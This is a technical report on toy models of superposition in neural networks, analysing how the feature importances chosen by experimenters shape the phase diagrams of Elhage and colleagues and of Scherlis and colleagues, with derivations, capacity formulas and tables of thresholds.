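# Experimenter-assigned feature importance and the phase diagrams of superposition

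## The toy model and the numbers its experimenters choose

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a floppy ear. A layer turns each input into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the layer's number of dimensions, or width. The dimensions of a hidden layer, which lies between the network's input and output, are called hidden dimensions.

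Many researchers think that networks represent features as directions. In large language models, *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) describes each feature as having a vector in the hidden space, with the hidden state for an input being roughly a weighted sum of the vectors of its active features. If the vectors are all at right angles to each other, the network can read one feature without picking up any other. But m dimensions have room for only m such vectors. With more features than that, some vectors overlap, and the readout for one feature picks up part of another. Researchers call this error interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adopts a definition of superposition that requires both overlap and some decoder that can recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

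Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a network does from its internal parts, have a practical interest in superposition. If each neuron responded to one feature, a list of neurons would be a list of features, but in practice many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. Superposition is a leading explanation, though not the only one. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that feature vectors at right angles to each other also produce mixed neurons when they do not line up with the neuron axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) add a safety reason in *Toy Models of Superposition*: anyone who wants to show that a model will never deliberately deceive would like to go through all of its features, and superposition makes them hard to list. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*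 (2026) recounts how their work helped lead to sparse autoencoders, which are tools for finding interpretable features in a language model.

Nobody knows the true list of features in a language model, so it is hard to check directly whether the model represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, avoided this problem by inventing the features themselves.

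### The model

The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. Feature i is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that it is non-zero is the feature probability p = 1 − S. At S = 0 the features are dense, meaning all of them are non-zero on practically every input. At S = 0.95 an input with 20 features has, on average, one non-zero entry. In the standard version the features are independent.

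The network has to squeeze x into m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Its i-th column, W_i, is the vector of feature i. To read the features back out, the network uses the same matrix, transposed, an arrangement known as tied weights. The readout for feature i is therefore the dot product of W_i with the hidden state, plus a constant:

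|W_i|² x_i + Σ_j≠i (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i

The first term is the signal and the sum in the middle is the interference. Elhage and colleagues tied the weights to make it clear which direction belongs to which feature, but tying can increase the error. Shi and colleagues show that in the simpler case of a purely linear readout, with unit vectors spread evenly through the space and features of equal variance, the tied error is n/m times the error of the best untied readout.

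ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. No feature in this model is ever negative, so the function can remove negative interference without harming any true value. The bias b is one learned constant per feature. When the network drops a feature, training moves its bias to the feature's average value, p/2 (own arithmetic), which is the best constant guess. When a feature shares its direction, a slightly negative bias pushes small positive interference below zero so that the ReLU removes it, but this also shrinks the true values a little.

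In the smallest case, two features share one hidden dimension with W = [1, −1], so they form an antipodal pair, lying in opposite directions along a single line. The input (0.6, 0) gives h = 0.6 and readouts of 0.6 and −0.6, which the ReLU turns into (0.6, 0), matching the input. The input (0.6, 0.4) gives h = 0.2 and the output (0.2, 0), so both features are off by 0.4 (own arithmetic). The pair fails only when both features are non-zero, which happens with probability p². A network that represents only the first feature and always outputs zero for the second fails whenever the second is non-zero, which happens with probability p.

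Shi and colleagues calculate the expected error for two features that are each on with probability p and otherwise off. The error is 2p² if the features share a dimension as an antipodal pair and p if one is kept and the other dropped, so sharing gives the lower error when p is below one half. They also show that sharing needs the ReLU, because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become.

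What remains is the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The importance of feature i, written I_i, is a number that the experimenter picks before training and multiplies by that feature's squared error. Elhage and colleagues introduced it because real features differ in how useful they are. In a network that tells dog breeds apart, for example, a floppy-ear detector may reduce the loss a great deal, while another feature barely helps.

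Importance, unlike sparsity, can't be measured from the input data. Counting non-zero entries gives a feature's sparsity, but two features with equal sparsity look alike in the data even if one counts a hundred times as much as the other in the loss. Only the ratios between importances matter, since multiplying them all by the same constant rescales the loss without changing the best solution.

### Measuring who gets the space

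Elhage and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for a feature. It can have a dimension to itself (dedicated), its direction can overlap with those of other features (shared), or its vector can shrink to about zero (dropped). A single number covers all three cases. Scherlis and colleagues call it capacity and describe it as the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets:

C_i = |W_i|⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

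The sum runs over all features, including i itself. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity dimensionality and write the formula slightly differently. Shi and colleagues note that multiplying the top and bottom of Elhage and colleagues' fraction by |W_i|² gives the same expression.

A dedicated feature has a dot product of zero with every other feature, so the only nonzero term in the denominator is (W_i·W_i)² = |W_i|⁴. This equals the numerator, so C_i = 1. For a feature in the antipodal pair W = [1, −1], the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 1, so C_i = 1/2. For a dropped feature, the ratio is 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set its capacity to 0.

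Capacity can also take other values between 0 and 1. If the second feature in the pair has a shorter vector, W = [1, −0.5], the first gets 0.8 of the dimension and the second 0.2 (own arithmetic). The two still add up to one, and Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities of all features cannot add up to more than m. The experiments therefore study how training divides a limited total capacity among the features. Capacity measures only geometry, so how accurately the network recovers a feature with a capacity of 1/2 also depends on how often its partner is active.

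### What the experimenters set by hand

Before each run, Elhage and colleagues had to choose n, m, the sparsity and the importance of every feature. They mostly set importances by formula, such as 0.7^i, which makes each feature count 0.7 times as much as the one before it. The table gives the main settings. Its fifth column, the importance of the first feature divided by that of the last, was calculated for this report.

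| Experiment | n | m | Importances | First ÷ last | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic demonstration | 20 | 5 | 0.7^i | about 880 | same for all features, varied between runs |
| Larger version | 80 | 20 | 0.9^i | about 4,100 | same for all, varied between runs |
| Two-feature phase diagram | 2 | 1 | 1 for the first; 0.1 to 10 for the second | 10 down to 0.1 | same for both, swept |
| Three-feature phase diagram | 3 | 2 | third feature's swept relative to the other two | swept | same for all, swept |
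| Polytopes | 400 | 30 | 1 for every feature | 1 | same for all, swept |
| Pentagon test | 5 | 2 | 1 for every feature | 1 | p = 0.05 for four features; the fifth varied |
| Hidden layer with a ReLU | 10 | 5 | 0.75^i | about 13 | same for all, varied between runs |
| Absolute value | 100 | 40 | 0.8^i | about 3.9 billion | same for all, varied between runs |

The last two rows use altered networks. One adds a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes the individual hidden neurons meaningful. The other must output the absolute value of each feature instead of the feature itself, so its inputs run from −1 to 1 and its weights are no longer tied.

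Nearly every row has a single sparsity for all features. The model allows each feature its own S_i, but Elhage and colleagues write that in practice they focus on the case where all are equal. The pentagon test is the exception. In the runs with a graded schedule, importance is therefore the only difference between features. They have the same distribution and frequency, so without the I_i their labels would be interchangeable.

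The experimenters also changed the importance schedule between experiments. Elhage and colleagues report that the larger version, with 80 features, looks essentially like a rescaled picture of the one with 20. They had raised the base from 0.7 to 0.9 to allow for the extra features, since under 0.7^i the twenty-first feature would have counted less than a thousandth as much as the first. Four steps of the new schedule multiply importance by 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, close to one step of the old one, and the larger network has four times as many features and dimensions (own arithmetic). The resemblance is therefore evidence about the effect of size only when the importance curve is stretched to fit the larger network. For the absolute-value experiment, they state that they chose the values to illustrate the phenomenon while keeping the network small enough to draw.

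*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) repeats the phase diagrams in networks that split computation among several sub-networks, but still sets the last feature's relative importance by hand, to values from 0.1 to 3. Guo and colleagues keep the 2022 architecture but give every feature equal importance. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) does the same when it varies sparsity and the ratio of features to dimensions.

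### The basic result

As a baseline, Elhage and colleagues trained the network without its output ReLU. Such a linear network always keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, at any sparsity. They adapt a known result about linear networks to show why. The loss then behaves like the sum of two parts:

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_i≠j I_j (W_j·W_i)²

The first part of the loss shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their vectors overlap. Importance multiplies both, so dropping or disturbing a more important feature raises the loss more. In the linear case, the second part always outweighs the gain from fitting in an extra feature.

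Adding the ReLU doesn't change the outcome when features are dense. In the network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, WᵀW is an identity matrix for the five most important features and zero for the other fifteen. The bias is zero for each feature the network keeps and equal to the feature's average value for each one it drops.

As sparsity rises, the network begins to represent more than five features. The less important features start to share dimensions, at first in antipodal pairs, while the most important keep their own. At high sparsity all the features share dimensions, positive interference appears, and the biases become negative to suppress it. A smaller example with five features of graded importance in two dimensions goes through similar stages. When the features are dense, the two most important each have their own dimension. At 80% sparsity, the four most important form two antipodal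 pairs and the fifth is not represented. At 90%, all five are represented, arranged as a pentagon.

The changes between these arrangements looked abrupt, so Elhage and colleagues drew phase diagrams. In the two-feature case, the axes are the second feature's importance and the sparsity common to both features. The colour at each point shows whether the second feature is dropped, shares a dimension with the first, or gets its own. They also calculated where the boundaries should fall by comparing the losses of a few fixed arrangements. In separate runs with all importances equal to 1, the vectors of features that shared dimensions clustered into regular polytopes, such as triangles and tetrahedra.

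Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, working from an early draft, each reproduced parts of these observations with their own code. This rules out a programming error as the cause, but it doesn't show how far the results depend on the set-up, because the replications used the same set-up.

The dense network keeps features 1 to 5 rather than, say, 16 to 20 only because the experimenters gave features 1 to 5 the larger numbers. It is less obvious whether the sharp boundaries, the order in which features begin to share, and the polytopes also depend on the assigned numbers. Elhage and colleagues list estimating the importance curve of a real model as an open problem. In the comments under *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, a set of programming exercises built on the toy model, a reader asked how importance might work for real models. The reply described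 it as a proxy for how much a feature reduces the loss when it is present, which can be independent of how often it is present.

A language model's training loss contains no list of importance weights I_i. Which of the 2022 results, then, follow from the weights the experimenters chose, and which come from the network, the data or the training? What in a real model's training would have the same effect as those weights have in the toy model?

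## The case that the diagrams predict what a network does with given features

On the most favourable reading of the 2022 experiments, importance has the role that temperature has in a phase diagram of water. Such a diagram shows whether water is ice, liquid or steam at each temperature and pressure, and it doesn't need to include the current temperature outside. Likewise, the diagrams of Elhage and colleagues would be conditional predictions of whether a trained network drops a feature, makes it share a dimension or gives it one of its own, given the importance and sparsity of that feature and the others. To test such a prediction, someone has to set these values by hand.

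### Importance as an assumption about the world

Elhage and colleagues say they believe that real features differ in importance. They also base their synthetic data on the beliefs that most features are rare and that there are far more features than neurons. They can support rarity with familiar facts, such as that most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Their only support for unequal importance is the example of the floppy-ear detector, with no measurements. In a footnote, they add that they often imagine an infinite list of features whose importances shrink towards zero.

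The belief also supports one of their working definitions of a feature, as a property that reliably gets its own neuron in a large enough network. They expect any given feature to get its own neuron at some network size, as long as the importance curve isn't flat.

The toy network needs explicit importances because no later layers use its output. In a complete dog classifier, later layers use the floppy-ear feature, and a poor readout of it leads to wrong answers and a higher loss. The toy network only reconstructs its input, so an error on one feature adds as much to the loss as an equal error on any other, unless the experimenter weights them differently. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, a blog post that extends the 2022 experiments, explains that these weights imitate the effect each feature would have on the loss further down a full-scale model.

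The same post objects that a single fixed importance per feature can't be right for a real model. A detector of repeated phrases might matter a great deal in a comedy and hardly at all in a tragedy, even if repetition is equally common in both. The post tests the effect of this by training networks with 20 features and 10 dimensions, in which ten features mattered only in "comedies" and the other ten only in "tragedies". The trained networks looked much like networks with fixed importances, although features that never matter at the same time might be expected to share dimensions more readily.

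There is a simple reason for this. If the context is independent of the feature values and the network can't see it, the expected loss is

Σ_i E[I_i] · E[(x_i − x′_i)²]

which is the ordinary toy loss with each importance replaced by its average (own arithmetic). A fixed number per feature therefore loses nothing in this case. The argument fails once the network can see the context. When the author set the feature values themselves to zero outside their context, the networks packed in more features and reached a lower loss. A language model can often tell a comedy from a tragedy, so it may represent "repetition in a comedy" as a feature in its own right. The diagrams could still be correct about given features, but someone applying them would need a different list of features.

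### The two-feature diagram as a prediction

The smallest diagram, with two features and one hidden dimension, shows how much of the network's behavior we can predict once the numbers are set. Let I be the second feature's importance, which for now is at most 1, the importance of the first feature.

If the network drops the second feature, the remaining squared error is the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. If the network stores the two as an antipodal pair, both readouts are off by the smaller of the two values whenever both features are non-zero, which gives an average squared error of p²/6 for each. Sharing has the lower loss when

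(1 + I) p²/6 < I (p/3 − p²/4), or p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

The boundary lies at p ≈ 0.57 for I = 1, 0.44 for I = 0.5, and 0.16 for I = 0.1 (own arithmetic). The less important the second feature is, the rarer both features must be before keeping it is worth the interference.

The experimenter chooses I and p, but the curve that separates the two regions follows from the squared error, the ReLU and the distribution of the features. Trained networks might not have matched that curve. Elhage and colleagues checked by training ten networks at each point of the grid, discarding the one with the highest loss and averaging the rest. They found the same broad regions as in their calculated diagram.

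With three features in two dimensions, the calculation also covers what happens to the other two features. The third feature can share a dimension with one of them, or it can have a dimension to itself while the other two share the remaining one. What happens to a feature therefore depends on its importance relative to the other features.

Comparing a few fixed arrangements can miss the best weights, which may lie between them or elsewhere. In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the expected loss exactly for the two-feature network without biases. In part of the diagram, the best weights change continuously from one arrangement towards another, which explains why the trained diagram looks blurred where its three regions meet. He also found a region, with dense features that both matter, where the two vectors point the same way, an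 arrangement that was not among the hand-picked candidates.

The method extends to much larger networks. Guo and colleagues compared the loss when a feature is dropped with the loss when it is kept, and correctly predicted how wide a network with 10,000 equally important features must be before it represents them all.

### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues (2022, revised 2025) replaced the comparison of candidates with an argument from economics. They treat the limit of m on total capacity as a budget that training divides among the features.

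Suppose the loss is a sum of terms, one per feature, and each term depends only on that feature's capacity. A feature's marginal return is how much the loss falls when the feature gets a little more capacity. If two features each have a fraction of a dimension and one has a higher marginal return, moving a little capacity to it from the other lowers the loss, so the division wasn't optimal. At the optimum, all features with fractional capacity must therefore have the same marginal return, and this common value acts as a threshold. A feature whose return stays above the threshold all the way up to a full dimension gets capacity 1, and one whose return is below it from the start gets 0.

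This explains why so many features in the 2022 experiments have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1. An unimportant feature stays at 0, and a very important one stops at 1, even though its return is still high, because no feature can use more than one dimension.

Whether any features share a dimension depends on how the return changes as a feature gains capacity. With diminishing returns, the first tenth of a dimension lowers the loss more than the last tenth. Splitting a dimension between two similar features therefore gives each the part that lowers the loss most. The split is stable because if one feature gains capacity, its return drops below the other's. With increasing returns, moving a little capacity from one feature to the other raises the recipient's return and lowers the other's, so the next transfer lowers the loss even more. This continues until one feature's capacity reaches 0 or 1,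 so in the optimum each feature either has its own dimension or is dropped.

This argument is not specific to any one network, but it assumes a loss that splits up by feature. Scherlis and colleagues built a model in which the split is exact.

### The quadratic model

The inputs x_i are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to compute a single number,

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

The network maps the n inputs to m hidden dimensions and outputs the sum of the squared hidden values plus a bias, |Wx|² + b. The loss is the squared difference between this output and y. Here the importance v_i is a coefficient of the function that the network has to compute, and the loss contains no importance weights. A feature with a large v_i matters because the right answer depends on it, which is closer to the case of the floppy ear than a multiplier on reconstruction error is. The data therefore also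 contain some information about importance, in the covariance between y and x_i².

The other quantity in the model is the kurtosis k of the features, which is their average fourth power when their variance is 1. A normal distribution has k = 3. Rare features have a higher kurtosis, because a feature that is usually zero must occasionally take large values to keep its variance at 1. If a feature is non-zero with probability p, and its non-zero values are uniformly distributed on an interval centered on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p). This gives 1.8 for a feature that is always non-zero and 9 for one that is non-zero a fifth of the time.

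With the best bias, the expected loss is

L = (k − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_i≠j (W_i·W_j)²

The first sum is the error from representing features too weakly or too strongly, and the second is interference. Sparsity affects the loss only through the factor k − 1. The error on a single feature involves x_i², so its square grows with the fourth power of x_i. The interference between two features involves the product x_i x_j, whose average square is 1 for independent features, no matter how rare they are. As features become sparser, leaving one out therefore adds more to the loss, while a given overlap adds the same amount.

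The definition of capacity makes it possible to write the interference suffered by feature i as |W_i|⁴(1/C_i − 1). The loss then splits by feature:

L = Σ_i [(k − 1)(|W_i|² − v_i)² + 2|W_i|⁴(1/C_i − 1)]

For a given capacity, setting the derivative with respect to |W_i|² to zero yields the best length,

|W_i|² = (k − 1) v_i C_i / ((k − 3) C_i + 2)

and the marginal return at that length is

−∂L/∂C_i = 2(|W_i|²/C_i)² = 2[(k − 1) v_i / ((k − 3) C_i + 2)]²

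Capacity now appears only in the denominator, multiplied by k − 3. As capacity grows, the return falls if k is above 3, stays constant if k equals 3, and rises if k is below 3.

For example, suppose two features with v = 1 have a single dimension between them. At k = 9, the total loss is 3.2 if they share the dimension equally and 8 if one feature gets all of it. At k = 1.8, the losses are 1.14 and 0.8 respectively. At k = 3, both are exactly 2 (own arithmetic).

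For k above 3, the features that share a dimension all have the same marginal return and therefore the same ratio |W_i|²/C_i. Call this ratio λ. It starts at (k − 1)v_i/2 for a feature with almost no capacity and falls to v_i for a feature with a full dimension. The rule for each feature follows:

- If (k − 1)v_i/2 is below λ, the network drops the feature.
- If v_i is above λ, the feature gets a dedicated dimension.
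- In between, it shares, with capacity C_i = ((k − 1)v_i/λ − 2)/(k − 3).

λ takes the value that makes the capacities add up to m, so it depends on the whole list of importances. Scherlis and colleagues also prove that vectors with the required capacities and lengths always exist.

### What importance decides and what the distribution decides

Suppose a network represents six features in three dimensions, five with importance 1 and the sixth with importance V. At k = 9, the network drops the sixth feature if V is below about 0.36 and gives it a dedicated dimension if V is above about 1.82. Between these values, the sixth feature's capacity rises smoothly with V. It is 0.12 at V = 0.5, 0.5 at V = 1 and 0.82 at V = 1.5 (own arithmetic). The other five features share the remaining capacity equally, so each gets 0.6 of a dimension when the sixth is dropped and 0.4 when the sixth has its own dimension.

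The values in the table are this report's own calculations, which apply the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues to the same six features at other levels of sparsity. The second column gives the feature probability that produces each kurtosis when non-zero values are uniformly distributed around zero.

| Kurtosis k | Feature probability p | Dropped if V is below | Dedicated if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
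| 3 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 36 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 2.30 |

At k = 3 the sharing band closes to the single point V = 1. This happens because k − 1 then equals 2, so both sums in the loss have the same weight and the problem becomes approximating a diagonal matrix by one of rank m. The best solution keeps the m largest entries, just as a linear network keeps the m most important features. Below k = 3, the sixth feature gets nothing at an importance of 0.99 and a whole dimension at 1.01.

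A feature's importance thus determines which phase it ends up in, but a shared phase exists only for some input distributions. When k is below 3, no choice of v_i makes sharing the better option. This is the theory's strongest reply to the suspicion that the experimenters built the result in. They chose the ranking of the features, but the existence of a shared phase and the kurtosis at which it appears follow from the mathematics.

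The width of the shared phase depends on both the list of importances and the feature distribution. For any list, the features that share dimensions have importances between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, so the most important of them can be at most (k − 1)/2 times as important as the least. How many features fit into that range depends on how steeply the list declines. With the schedule v_i = 0.7^i, about four fit at k = 9 and about eight at k = 36. Given 20 such features, five dimensions and k = 9, the diagrams predict that the first three features get their own dimensions, the next four have capacities of 0.98, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.12, and the remaining thirteen get nothing (own arithmetic).

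### How far the theory carries over

Scherlis and colleagues trained networks of both kinds, with several activation functions, and found the same general layout each time, with a sharp jump from dropped to dedicated at mild sparsity and a shared region at high sparsity. The capacities match less closely. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, they stay near 1/2 across a large part of the shared region, while in the quadratic model they rise smoothly. When there are many more features than dimensions, a feature in the Elhage model can also share dimensions with others even if it is orders of magnitude more important than any of them, which never happens in the quadratic model.

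The mismatch arises partly because capacity depends on squared dot products and so ignores their sign. Two vectors that point the same way, W = [1, 1], have the same capacities as an antipodal pair. The two arrangements also have the same loss in the quadratic model, but not in the ReLU model, because W = [1, 1] copies the value of a single non-zero feature into both outputs (own arithmetic). The ReLU loss therefore doesn't split into parts that depend on capacity alone, and the budget argument holds for it only roughly.

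Importance is also scaled differently in the two models, so the numbers on the axes of their diagrams do not match. In the quadratic model, leaving out a feature adds (k − 1)v_i² to the loss, so dropping a feature with V = 1.82 adds 3.3 times as much as dropping one with V = 1 (own arithmetic). In the ReLU model, the increase is proportional to I_i itself.

The budget argument also assumes that the network uses all of its capacity. In the quadratic model, this follows because the marginal return is always positive. For the ReLU model, researchers have observed it in trained networks. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a network uses all of its capacity, the hidden space divides into subspaces at right angles to each other. Every feature lies entirely within one subspace, and features in different subspaces do not interfere. Within a subspace, a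 feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length. In the quadratic model, all sharing features lie in one such subspace, and λ is the constant of proportionality.

Shi and colleagues also caution that the kurtosis threshold holds for independent, centred features and a quadratic objective, so k = 3 can't be treated as a general limit for sparse features. They add that the threshold describes the optimum, which gradient descent may not reach.

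### What the view leaves open

Some evidence from real networks fits the sparsity axis. Elhage and colleagues point to InceptionV1, an image classifier in which the share of neurons that respond to several unrelated things increases from early to late layers. Late layers detect more specific, and therefore rarer, things, such as floppy ears rather than edges, so the diagrams would predict more sharing there. But the pattern was already known, and the explanation relies on a plausible guess about how rare the features are. The example also provides no evidence about importance, because nobody had an importance value for any feature of InceptionV1.

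The view's main concession is that it takes the importances as given and doesn't explain which importances real features have. The quadratic model comes closer to explaining them by making v_i part of the task, but Scherlis and colleagues still had to specify the task. Applying the budget argument to a trained network would require knowing its features and how the loss changes as each one gains or loses capacity. Scherlis and colleagues say they have no general way to define capacity across architectures and loss functions. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition itself to carry over to real networks but are much less sure that the geometry will.

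Unless the importances are known, the theory rules out very little about any particular feature. At k = 9, the sixth feature in the example is dropped at V = 0.3, shares a dimension at V = 1 and has its own dimension at V = 2. An observer who finds it sharing can infer that V is between 0.36 and 1.82, but only by assuming the theory is correct, so the same observation can't also test the theory.

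## The case that the diagrams restate the chosen importances

The 2022 experiments can be read as restating the importances that the experimenters chose. They assigned the highest importance to feature 1 and the lowest to feature 20, then trained the network to minimize a loss built from those numbers. In the resulting plots, feature 1 has a dimension to itself and feature 20 has none. The strongest form of the objection is that every part of a phase diagram is a function of the quantities on its axes. Anyone can write down the whole loss before training and use calculus to find its minimum, and gradient descent is a slower way to find the same minimum. On this view, a trained network that matches the calculated diagram confirms that the optimizer works but provides no evidence about which features a network would favor if nobody had ranked them.

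The closest published criticisms of the toy model concern choices other than importance. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* describes the model as designed to encourage superposition, but it is referring to the sparsity. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a blog post, points out that such models imply a world with very many features "by construction". It also suggests that the toy model is wrong to penalize all positive interference, since real networks presumably learn to ignore small amounts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists varying importance among the properties that the toy model assumes features to have, and Elhage and colleagues present it as one of their three major assumptions. The choice is therefore openly stated, and the dispute is over how much of the results it explains.

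### Three senses of "fixed in advance"

The loss formula can fix a result in advance. With importances of 0.7^i, it weights an error on feature 1 about 1.43 times as much as an equal error on feature 2, which a reader can see without solving anything.

A result can also be derived from the loss by algebra. For example, the feature probability at which two features begin to share a dimension does not appear in the formula, but one can calculate it by hand before training a network.

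A result is fixed in the strictest sense if it stays the same for any activation function, any starting weights and any amount of training. Few statements about the trained weights are fixed in this sense, but the list of importances is, because training changes W and b but never I_i.

The objection sounds most damaging when these senses run together, so that "you could have calculated it" slides into "you put it there".

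### The linear network returns the schedule

The objection is at its best against the network without a ReLU. In the two-part loss given earlier for that network, the terms that contain I_j add up to I_j multiplied by a squared distance. This is the distance between an input in which only feature j is on, with value 1, and the network's output for that input. All outputs lie in an m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space, because W has only m rows. The closest the output can come to the input is therefore the input's perpendicular projection onto that subspace. If C_j is the squared length of this projection, the remaining squared distance is 1 − C_j, and the lowest loss for a given subspace is

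L = Σ_j I_j (1 − C_j)

Each C_j lies between 0 and 1, the C_j add up to m, and for these weights C_j is exactly the feature's capacity (own arithmetic). So m units of capacity are available, with at most one unit per feature. Capacity given to feature j lowers the loss at a constant rate of I_j per unit, so the loss is lowest when each of the m most important features gets one unit.

The same algebra shows why sparsity makes no difference here. With independent features and the best bias, the expected loss is this formula multiplied by the variance of a single feature, p/3 − p²/4, so changing p rescales the loss without moving its minimum (own arithmetic).

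The linear network's ranking of features reproduces the importances the experimenter assigned. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and importances of 0.7^i, the network represents the five features with the largest assigned importances. The remaining loss is the sum of the other fifteen importances, about 17% of the total (own arithmetic).

In the linear network, even the pattern of dedicated dimensions depends on the importances being unequal. If they all equal 1, every m-dimensional subspace gives the same loss, n − m, so the loss does not favor dedicated dimensions. With three equally important features in two dimensions, the loss is 1 whether the network drops one feature or spreads all three vectors evenly around a circle with squared length 2/3 (own arithmetic). If the third importance is lowered to 0.9, dropping that feature gives a loss of 0.9, while the even spread gives 0.97.

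### Two features in one dimension

With the ReLU restored, the objection is harder to make for the smallest diagram. The network can drop feature 2, drop feature 1, or store the two as an antipodal pair. When the ratio r = I₂/I₁ is at most 1, the boundary worked out earlier applies, and the pair has the lowest loss if p < 4r/(2 + 5r). When r is above 1, the features swap roles and the condition becomes p < 4/(5 + 2r), so the threshold is about 0.16 at both r = 0.1 and r = 10.

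On a logarithmic importance axis, the shared region is therefore a symmetrical tent with its peak at r = 1 and p = 4/7. Above the peak, a vertical line at r = 1 separates "feature 2 dropped" from "feature 2 dedicated", and the ReLU network, like the linear one, keeps whichever feature has the larger assigned importance. Solving the condition for r gives the range of importance ratios over which sharing is best at each feature probability (own arithmetic).

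| Feature probability p | Lowest r that shares | Highest r that shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.027 | 37.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 198 |

When p is below 0.16, every importance ratio that Elhage and colleagues plotted falls inside the shared region, so varying importance within the plotted range does not change the outcome for features this rare.

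The importances enter the boundary only through r. The other constants come from the squared error and from the distribution of the non-zero values. Elhage and colleagues call their uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and say that an exponential or power-law one would also be very natural. If a feature that is on always has the value 1, the same three arrangements give the condition p < r/(1 + 2r), and the peak of the tent falls from 0.57 to 0.33 with no change in any importance (own arithmetic). A critic's list of what the experimenters put in by hand should therefore include the distribution of values as well as the importance schedule.

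These calculations compare fixed arrangements and do not search for the best weights. This matters most for the claim that the boundaries are sharp. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" to mean a discontinuous change. They point out that the loss curves of two arrangements cross, so the slope of the lowest loss jumps at the crossing. At r = 0.5, for example, the slope drops from 0.22 to 0.06 as p rises past 0.44 (own arithmetic). But the lowest of several smooth curves nearly always has a kink where two cross. A calculation that allows only three arrangements must therefore show abrupt changes between them, whether or not a network free to choose any weights would change abruptly.

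Only the trained networks can therefore provide evidence of sharpness, and their diagram is blurred where the three regions meet, as we would expect from McGrath's solution. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization*, a blog post that redraws the two-feature diagram without a bias term, also reports that the trained version is noisy and close to the calculated one, but not a perfect match.

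### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues compared four arrangements for the three-feature diagram. The network can drop the third feature, drop one of the other two, pair the third with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the third its own dimension. If the first two features have importance 1 and the third has importance r, the losses with unit vectors are respectively r(p/3 − p²/4), p/3 − p²/4, (1 + r)p²/6 and 2p²/6 (own arithmetic).

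For r below 1, the network either drops the third feature or has it share a dimension, and the boundary between these outcomes is the same curve as before, p = 4r/(2 + 5r). For r above 1, the third feature always has its own dimension, and only p determines what happens to the other two. They share the remaining dimension when p is below 4/7, and the network drops one of them when p is above 4/7.

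The line between "shared" and "dedicated" for the third feature is therefore exactly r = 1 at every sparsity below the peak. It comes from comparing 1 + r with 2, which shows which two of the three features have the smallest importances. This part of the diagram restates the importance schedule as directly as anything in the linear network does.

Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth arrangement, in which all three features share both dimensions as a triangle. With unit vectors at 120 degrees and no bias, the triangle has a loss of (2 + r)(p²/8 + p³/24). By this report's own arithmetic, at least one of the two arrangements with a pair has a lower loss for every r and p. The omission therefore doesn't affect the comparison, but it remains unclear what networks with adjustable lengths and biases would do.

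### How the schedule spaces out the sharing

The two-feature boundary also explains much of the best-known picture in the 2022 paper. In that picture, features in a larger network begin to share dimensions one after another as sparsity rises, starting with the less important ones.

Suppose a network has five dimensions, each of which can hold one feature or an antipodal pair. Features 1 to 5 start with one dimension each. To represent feature 6, the network must put it opposite a feature that has a dimension to itself, and disturbing feature 5 adds the least loss. The pairing lowers the total loss when the two-feature condition holds, with r equal to the importance of feature 6 divided by that of feature 5. Feature 7 then joins feature 4, feature 8 joins feature 3, and so on. If the importances are b^i, the successive ratios are b, b³, b⁵, b⁷ and b⁹. The table gives the feature probability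 below which each new pair lowers the loss (own arithmetic).

| Base b of the schedule | First pair | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The figures for very rare features are rough, because networks then switch from pairs to other arrangements, but the pattern is clear. With the base of 0.7 that Elhage and colleagues used, sharing spreads gradually from the fifth feature to the first as p falls from 0.51 to 0.07. With a base of 0.9, the same spread happens between 0.55 and 0.39. With equal importances, all five features have the same threshold, so none begins to share before another.

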